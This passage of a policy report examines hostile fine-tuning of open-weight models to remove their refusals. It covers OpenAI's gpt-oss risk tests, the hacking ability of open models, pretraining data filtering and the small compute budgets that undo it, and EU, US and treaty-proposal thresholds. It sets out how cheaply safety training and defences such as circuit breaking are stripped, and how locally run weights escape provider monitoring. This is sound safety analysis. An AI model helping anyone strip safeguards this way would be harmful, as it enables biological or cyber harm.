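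Training the model not to refuse requests cut its refusals to near zero and left its general test scores intact. In biology, the team used reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers to specialist questions while it searched the web. They also trained it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts. In cybersecurity, the model practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system prepared for the exercise to find a hidden piece of text. The team trained it on school and university-level challenges and kept the professional ones, along with five simulated computer networks, for the final test.

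Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it below "High" capability, the level at which the company expects a model to add significantly to the risk of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The table gives the biology results.

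| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers (Gryphon) | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

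Before fine-tuning, the model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused the questions. Afterward, it scored higher than human experts. It still did worse than experts at debugging laboratory procedures, despite targeted training. Running many copies and taking the most common answer did not help. The fine-tuned model also scored below o3 in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for the release. First, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even training with the company's best methods had not achieved this. Second, OpenAI judged that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

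Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison behind the second answer was uneven. They gave gpt-oss hostile training and a web browser, but not the other open models. With equal treatment, the others would probably have scored higher, so gpt-oss added, if anything, less than the table suggests, which favours release.

The answer to the first question is less certain. Like any such test, OpenAI's gives only a minimum for what attackers could achieve, and that minimum goes out of date as training methods improve. The test also compared gpt-oss with o3, which was below OpenAI's High threshold for biology, although OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The similar scores show that gpt-oss was close to o3, but not how far it was from the threshold.

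OpenAI also set the threshold, did the training and judged the result. SecureBio helped with some of the testing, but the published account leaves out most of the details to avoid helping attackers. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the whole experiment and the public has to rely on OpenAI's word.

Comparing each release with what is already available has another weakness as a general policy. If developers may release any model that adds little, many small additions can add up to a large one that no single release caused.

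### Stronger models since

The stock of capable open-weight models has grown quickly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had similar overall abilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In tests by UK AISI, GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier. CAISI later tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build exploits for real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders.

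GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further. Z.ai trained it specifically to find software flaws, and it beat the leading American models on a test of that skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). As a precaution, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while selected security firms examined the model, then released all 320 billion of them under a licence that allows almost any use (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

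These releases strengthen OpenAI's case on gpt-oss, because an attacker interested in hacking now has little reason to spend a million dollars improving it when a much more capable model is free. They also show that the second question offers little protection. After GLM-5.3, a developer could release a model with serious hacking ability and truthfully report that it added almost nothing to what was already available. Only the answer to the first question, about what the model can do in absolute terms, would still count against release. An honest tester asking that question about GLM-5.3 would have to count the exploits it can build before any hostile training.

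The amount of harm that has followed is disputed. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month since its release. Lambert argues that this weakens the case for banning open models. It is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and attribution is difficult when the attacker runs the model privately. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers used to hold back from using the best models because the hosting companies could see what the attackers did. GLM-5.2 removed that deterrent because it runs on eight H200 chips, which anyone can rent or own. At $5 an hour each, those chips cost $960 a day, so using such a model for a week costs far more than removing its refusals.

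Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. According to Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because American commercial models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers would achieve much when attackers can get comparable models elsewhere. That is a good argument against one country acting alone, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a model more dangerous than any yet available.

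### Leaving the material out of pretraining

If attackers can always remove refusals, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. OpenAI partly did this with gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous biological text and roughly halving the data from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and found no effect. The remaining data was evidently enough for gpt-oss to learn the subject.

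O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a much more thorough filter. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model by the 6 × N × D rule. They trained one model on all the data. For another, they discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of terms associated with dangerous biology, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. For a third, they used a gentler filter in the final stage, in which a small language model checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

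The filtering was cheap compared with pretraining. It took a day and a half on 80 H100s, which costs about $14,000 at $5 per chip-hour. The small model that reread documents used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46 per cent of the questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, and this flaw could have hidden the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other language models could not answer from the options alone. They also made a harder, 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but they did as well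 as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, twice adjusting all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models resisted this better than any others in the experiment. The rival defence, circuit breaking, is extra training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects. It failed more than ten times sooner. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

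Filtering did not stop a model from answering questions about a relevant scientific abstract when the researchers gave it the text. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This matters less if the attacker needs only a passage that a search engine can supply, because, as O'Brien and colleagues observe, a person could read it without the model. An agent that can find, combine and apply many such passages would be a greater worry, but these models were too weak to test that.

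Filtering training data does not seem to work for every kind of harm either. Models trained without toxic writing can still produce it, and in follow-up tests they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than ordinary models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. They also tried teaching the models false biology, but this did no better than filtering alone and often raised the test scores.

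The researchers are modest about their main result because anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably manage several thousand more for very little money. They expect data to be the main obstacle. The hostile fine-tuning used 24,453 documents from the makers of WMDP, who spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Collecting truly dangerous material might take expertise and tens of thousands of dollars, though nobody has measured how good such a collection has to be.

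### Filtered protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) measures what obstacles to hostile fine-tuning remain once an attacker has the data. It studies models trained on proteins instead of text. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and the model learns by filling in hidden letters. Such models help to design drugs and vaccines, and developers usually publish the weights. Some developers already leave viral sequences out of the training data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

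The team pretrained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. Some were trained on all the data and others on data with viral proteins removed. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins and took out 4.8 per cent of the entries in the database.

Filtering worked better in larger models. Models generally get better at predicting how a mutation will affect a protein as they grow. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. Much of the shortfall on viral proteins came from retroviruses, the viral family for which the unfiltered models' predictions were best.

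Then the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they performed as well as unfiltered models of the same size. They tested performance only at intervals, so the table gives the compute required as ranges. The last column converts the highest figure in each row to dollars at the study's assumed price of $4 per H100-hour.

| Weights | To restore filling in hidden letters (10^18 FLOP) | To restore predicting mutations (10^18 FLOP) | Highest cost |
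|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 | Under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | Under 0.15 | About $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 | About $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 | About $79 |

As a side effect, the models' performance on non-viral proteins fell slightly, by less than a tenth of the amount they regained on viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising amount of compute needed for recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but that depends on why it rises. Each token takes more compute to process in a larger model, and the team also concluded that larger models need more tokens to recover. By the 6 × N × D rule, the 150-million-weight model needed roughly 300 to 500 million tokens to regain its skill at filling in letters, and the 650-million-weight model needed about 1.1 billion. The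 range for the largest model is 0.8 to 1.3 billion, which is too wide to show whether the number of tokens needed is still growing. If it has levelled off at about a billion, the compute needed will rise only in proportion to the number of weights.

The two research teams agree that filtering can remove a chosen ability while leaving others nearly untouched, but they interpret the fine-tuning results differently. O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same figure as roughly the amount needed to undo the defence, and estimate that a single run costs about $50. They describe their own result as evidence that filtering is "not durable". The amounts of computation are close, so much of the disagreement is about whether $50 or $80 is a lot to spend.

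In *Deep Ignorance*, training on harmless text from Wikipedia restored none of the filtered knowledge. But training the largest protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of its gap in predicting viral mutations on one set of tests and 33 per cent on another. The comparison is loose, because the measurements taught the protein model the task it was then tested on, while Wikipedia does not teach a model to answer biology questions. Still, it suggests that filtering is better at keeping out facts than at keeping out a skill the model can learn from related examples.

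Neither study tested a model close to the current frontier. The protein experiment used one type of model, trained once at each size, and its tests measure prediction rather than the ability to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model answered half of the standard WMDP questions correctly, well below what good models of that size can score. Several commercial developers have reported filtering their data, but UK AISI notes that they have not published how they do it or how well it works.

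### The size of the budgets withstood

The computation behind the *Deep Ignorance* result is easy to work out. For 300 million tokens and 6.9 billion weights:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, one H100 does this in under nine hours, costing about $43 and using about 6 kilowatt-hours of electricity. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. If those 17 hours cover all four of their runs, as Maiwald and colleagues assume, each run took between eight and nine chip-hours on average, which closely matches the calculated time.

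The best published defence for an open-weight language model has withstood a fine-tuning run about three times the size of the $15 run with which this subject began. Few monitoring schemes would detect a run of either size. Physical detection becomes more realistic nearer the scale of a thousand H100s running for a day. To force an attacker to use that much compute, the defence would have to withstand roughly 2,800 times as much training as anyone has tried on it.

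Larger models would raise the cost, but perhaps not by enough. If recovery takes a billion tokens whatever the model's size, as the protein results loosely suggest, a 70-billion-weight model would need 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 290 hours on one chip and $1,500. A model that used a trillion weights for every token would need about $21,000, or a hundred chips for less than two days. That price would stop most hobbyists, but it is about a fiftieth of the smallest budget OpenAI gave its imagined attacker. A customer renting a hundred chips for two days would also look like many other customers.

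Regulators might do better to monitor access to training data. The protein models mostly had to be trained on a viral family to perform well on it, which Maiwald and colleagues regard as an encouraging sign for controls on access to sequences. Such controls would come too late for most viruses, because their sequences are already public. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues used are available only on application, so their distributor has a list of applicants. Such a list would miss anyone who assembled a similar collection from published papers, and most of the people on it would be safety researchers.

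## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

None of the outsiders' fine-tuning runs described so far would normally have made anyone responsible for a new AI model under European Union law. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and supplies it on the European market under their own name. The Act's preamble recognises that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider. The rule now in use comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

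The Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, with exceptions for unusually narrow or unusually versatile models. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above that threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can add other models because of their capabilities or impact.

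### A third of the original computation

In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to judge, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

For ordinary language models, the guidelines estimate computation with the same 6 × N × D rule used earlier. The number of weights, N, is the same in both runs, so it cancels:

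6 × N × D(modification) > ⅓ × 6 × N × D(original)

D(modification) > ⅓ × D(original)

So full fine-tuning exceeds the threshold when it processes more than a third as many tokens as the original training. The 70-billion-weight model in the $15 example was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion to become its provider. The example used 10 million, which is 1/500,000 of that amount. With LoRA, which takes about a third less computation per token, the modifier would need about 7.5 trillion.

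The Commission chose a relative test so that small and large models would be treated equally, and they are, because the number of weights, N, cancels out of the ratio. But the threshold also rises with the amount of pretraining data. One of the Commission's examples is a model with only 600 million weights that was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A modifier could fine-tune it on nearly 12 trillion tokens and stay below the threshold.

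When a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took to train, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) if it does not. The example run used 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/800,000 of the higher threshold and 1/8,000 of the lower one.

These fallbacks can be much stricter than the main test. Pretraining the example model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk line, so a modifier who knew nothing about its training would face the lower fallback. That threshold is 63 times lower than a third of the model's actual training compute. Anyone planning a large run therefore has good reason to look up the original model's size and training data, which developers of open-weight models often publish.

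Even an attacker with the million-dollar budget that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss-120b would probably not become a provider. That budget buys about 200,000 H100-hours, and OpenAI reports in its model card that training the model took 2.1 million. If both runs used the chips equally efficiently, the attack would use about a tenth of the original training compute, which is below the one-third threshold.

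### Duties and reasons

A modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Free, open-source releases without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but still need the copyright policy and the summary.

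If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model and protect it against theft, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

The Commission expects a training run above the one-third threshold to change a model significantly and use a lot of new data, so it considers documentation and copyright duties justified. It also thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". In its published answers to questions about the guidelines, the Commission adds that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

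These are good reasons to regulate modifiers above the line but weaker reasons to ignore those below it, because they do not show that smaller runs leave a model's risks unchanged. In Volkov's experiments, less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip undid a 70-billion-weight model's safety training, which suggests that small runs can change those risks.

In principle, the Commission could still act against a small modification, because the one-third figure in its guidelines is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. But the Commission's published answers say that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed a third, which leaves less room for exceptions. Neither the guidelines nor the answers are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

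The test appears to have stayed the same since. The European Commission repeated it, with the same fallbacks, in a Q&A that was online in April 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that year, bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, as Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. The amendment also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Like the United Kingdom's criminal law on image models, this ban does not depend on how much computation was used, so someone can break it with a very cheap fine-tune.

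### Checking the modifier's own estimate

Modifiers work out for themselves whether they have exceeded the one-third threshold. The Commission lets them estimate compute with the 6 × N × D rule or from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Either method is acceptable if the modifier's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that used 43 per cent of the original model's compute could therefore estimate in good faith that it had used just under a third. Providers are supposed to record their assumptions, but a modifier that concludes it stayed below the threshold does not have to file anything.

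The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). It can demand information from providers, evaluate their models, and ask them to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

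The Office quickly began using these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. It still prefers technical discussions and keeps formal measures for when those fail, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Draft rules from October would give it longer to build a case. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

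These powers work best against a known company that keeps records. The Office could ask for training logs and cloud bills, then compare them with the company's estimate. Evaluating the model would help less, because its capabilities are weak evidence of how many operations were used to train it. The guidelines list no power to inspect a data centre or take readings from chips.

The Office would also have to suspect a particular modifier before it could ask for anything, and its powers apply to providers, so a modifier may deny being one. Complaints and whistleblowers could alert the Office to a company with many employees, but they are unlikely to reveal one person with a rented chip. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model purely for private use has generally not placed it on the market, so the provider rules would not apply, however large the training run.

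### Derived models in American law

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model, while a smaller run would have produced only a "derivative".

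The Californian threshold was fixed at 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that was 30 per cent of the original computation, close to the European third. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it would have been 3 per cent, while the European threshold would have grown tenfold.

SB 1047 would also have addressed fine-tuning runs below its threshold, by requiring the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or materially enabled critical harm. The original developer would therefore have been partly responsible for a cheap, hostile fine-tune. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks.

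California's later law, SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law's duties apply to developers who have themselves used that much computation, so it doesn't cover someone who adds a small training run to another company's model.

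The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The June clause is therefore evidence of what worried legislators, but a less reliable guide to what New York will enforce from January 2027. The $5 million threshold is also far above the cost of the reasoning models described earlier, such as s1 (at most $35 of chip time) and VibeThinker (about $8,000).

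European developers do not have to count the computation that trained a distillation teacher. For a model without systemic risk, they count only the computation that directly updates the weights, so they also leave out the computation used to generate the teacher's answers. When assessing whether a model has systemic risk, they must count the computation used to generate training data, including examples they later discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. The thousand s1 examples are public, so another developer could train on them without counting the computation Gemini used to generate them.

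Pistillo and Villalobos propose closing this gap by adjusting how computation is counted. They cite MiniMA, a model distilled from a Llama model using a fiftieth of the computation, and recommend that regulators allow for a reduction of up to about tenfold. An authority could then count 10^25 FLOP used to train a distilled model as 10^26 FLOP used to train an ordinary one.

### Small modifications that add up

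Computation thresholds also give developers a reason to split up their training. Pistillo and Villalobos imagine a company whose model is just below a threshold. Training a bigger model from scratch would exceed it, so the company trains the existing model further, again using less than the threshold amount. If the law counts the runs separately, the company avoids regulation even though the combined computation exceeds the threshold. They were writing mainly about a 2023 US executive order that didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

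The AI Act closes the simplest version of this loophole by counting cumulative computation, and the original provider must update the count throughout the model's life. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the one-third test applies only to outsiders, and everything the original provider does after the main training run counts as part of the same model.

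The rule still leaves a gap when a different company does the second training run. Suppose that one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 1.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the second company used only a sixth of the original computation, so it is not a provider under the one-third test, and the first company did not do the training that took the model over the threshold.

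The Commission's consultation draft would have covered this case. Hacker and Holweg report in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the draft made a modifier responsible if the combined computation first crossed 10^25 FLOP. They approve of this rule because it stops companies from splitting up development to avoid their duties. The section on modifiers in the final version omits the rule. An annex tells developers who start from existing weights to include the computation used to produce those weights, but that helps only if somebody counts as the provider.

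If three companies modified a model in succession, each adding just under a third of the computation used to train the version it received, the total would reach about 2.4 times the original amount (1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33). The guidelines do not settle whether each company should compare its added computation with that of the version it received or that of the original model, or whether a single company must add together its own separate runs.

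Pistillo and Villalobos propose to count fine-tuning towards a threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original computation, whether in one run or several. They derived this figure from a scaling law, an empirical formula linking training computation to a model's error in predicting text. In data from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, they estimated random variation in that error at about 1 per cent, so they required a 2 per cent improvement to be reasonably sure that the model had got better. In the formula, error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15. The increase in computation needed is therefore:

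0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4 per cent

By the same formula, the EU's one-third threshold corresponds to an improvement of about 4 per cent. The next table compares the thresholds with the $15 example, assuming $5 per chip-hour. The percentage thresholds are calculated for that example's 70-billion-weight model, but SB 1047's threshold would have applied only to much larger models.

| Line for fine-tuning | Computation (FLOP) | Multiple of the example run | Approximate cost |
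|---|---|---|---|
| EU fallback, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 8,000 | $116,000 |
| 15 per cent of the original | 9.5 × 10^23 | 225,000 | $3.3 million |
| EU test, a third of the original | 2.1 × 10^24 | 500,000 | $7.3 million |
| EU fallback, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 800,000 | $11.6 million |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | 7 million | $104 million |

Cumulative counting is a sensible way to deal with companies that split up expensive projects. It does almost nothing about cheap fine-tuning, because somebody would have to repeat the example run 225,000 times to reach even the 15 per cent line. The derivation also uses the wrong measure for this purpose, because a model's average error on general text may barely change when the model stops refusing dangerous requests.

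Even for capabilities, 15 per cent may be too high. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge an experiment in which further training with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original computation drastically improved a model's performance on particular tasks. Adding up training runs by different people would also require a reliable record of which model was derived from which, and most public models have no such record.

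### Testing capabilities and consequences

An authority could test what the modified model does instead of counting compute. The Commission says it may use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg consider a stricter version for modifications, in which every fine-tune counts as substantial unless thorough evaluations show that the risks have not materially changed. This would catch fine-tunes that remove a model's refusals, because a fairly small set of harmful requests can reveal the change. It would also make a hospital that fine-tunes a model to write better discharge letters pay for a safety evaluation. Hacker and Holweg accept that many such organisations lack the staff or equipment to do one.

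Hacker and Holweg prefer a hybrid test. A modifier would become a provider either by using more than a third of the computation used to train the original model or by creating a major new risk. To find such risks, the modifier would carry out a "consequence scan", a simplified form of the analysis engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice them. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the scan, but training a chatbot on conspiracy theories or hate speech would fail it, however little computation the training took. The test would also cover some changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files.

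The hybrid fits the evidence on cheap fine-tuning much better than a computation threshold alone. It would be less predictable, though, since two careful companies could examine the same modification and disagree about whether the risk was major. It also relies on modifiers to assess their own work, which someone removing safeguards for criminal purposes will not do honestly. Its main advantage in such a case would be that an authority that later found the modified model on sale could treat the seller as a provider without proving that the training used trillions of tokens.

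### The case for duties on the original developer

Any rule that covers small modifications will apply to many harmless people. Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. The paper adds that modifiers range from students to multinational companies, and that many know too little about the original model's training to judge how their changes might affect it.

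Williams and colleagues also found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm, and they expect more cases as the number of modifiers grows. They would regulate a modifier only if the modification was likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and a duty on the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk.

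They expect duties on the original developer to be necessary whatever lawmakers decide about modifiers. One developer can take a precaution once, before thousands of people adapt the model. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue for regulating at the source because safeguards are usually cheapest there. Such duties on the developer can also limit what malicious modifiers do, because the developer acts before they get the model.

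What a developer can do to prevent dangerous modifications depends on how it releases the model. A company that keeps the weights can refuse dangerous training data or stop offering fine-tuning. A company that plans to release them can first test how dangerous others could make the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or filter the pretraining data. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* held up against about $43 worth of hostile training, which is a small amount, so the only reliable precaution for a sufficiently dangerous model may be to withhold the weights. That would also deny the model to the researchers and small companies that the light rules on modifying models are meant to protect.

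The Commission's reasoning partly supports this division of labour. If the original provider cannot foresee the effects of modifications above the one-third line, it can presumably foresee some of those below it, including the well-documented removal of refusals. If so, a provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk should allow for cheap hostile fine-tuning in its risk assessment. But the 70-billion-weight model in the example took less than 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, so the duty to assess systemic risk would not ordinarily apply to it. Unless the Commission designated that model as posing systemic risk, neither its developer nor the person who spent $15 fine-tuning it would have to assess what the modified version could do.

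## A draft treaty that caps fine-tuning

The European threshold for modified models rises with the computation used to train the original. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, would instead set one fixed limit on how much further anyone may train an existing model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until it can be done safely. They think such a system, built with present methods, could cause human extinction, and that the halt might have to last for decades.

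The United States and China would lead the coalition of states running the treaty, and either could veto its decisions. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. Few plans of this kind limit fine-tuning. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI internationally, and only MIRI's caps post-training computation. Another, *A Narrow Path*, would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, but it specifies no amount of computation.

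### The limits and the time they take to reach

The draft counts any process that adjusts a model's weights as training. Its definition of post-training also includes any training on a model that existed before the treaty took effect, so inspectors would not have to distinguish fine-tuning from continued pretraining for those older models.

| Training computation | Rule | Time on 16 H100s at full speed | Multiple of the $15 run |
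|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 2,400 |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned if it is post-training | 73 days | 24,000 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | 731 days | 240,000 |

Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

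The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster faster than 16 H100s at a declared site that inspectors can visit. It measures other chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. At full speed, an H100 performs 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, so the time 16 of them need to reach the lowest limit is:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

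The chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and Scher and colleagues get the same figure by assuming it runs at half its peak 8-bit speed. They call this realistic but optimistic. At 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed, the rate assumed earlier for real training runs, reaching the three limits takes about 18 days, six months and five years.

### Why the drafters chose these numbers

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing them afterward may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI argues that this uncertainty is a reason to set the limits on computation low, just as a driver in fog should brake if there is a cliff somewhere ahead.

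The 10^24 limit is lower than the computation used for some models already public in 2025, such as gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the limit below them partly to allow for better algorithms. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and MIRI thinks it has recently fallen much faster.

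The drafters wanted the lower limits to leave ordinary users alone. A hobbyist would not use 10^22 FLOP by accident, and few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps all the limits and compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university lab's.

A higher registration threshold would be easier to enforce, but it would let owners of unregistered clusters train much faster. A hundred H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. The same run would take two years on 16 H100s, and MIRI suggests that somebody might notice a run of such unprecedented length. But it concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

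The argument from run length is much weaker for the post-training limit. Large developers often train for several months, so a run of 73 days, or even six months, would not stand out.

### What a cap on post-training can stop

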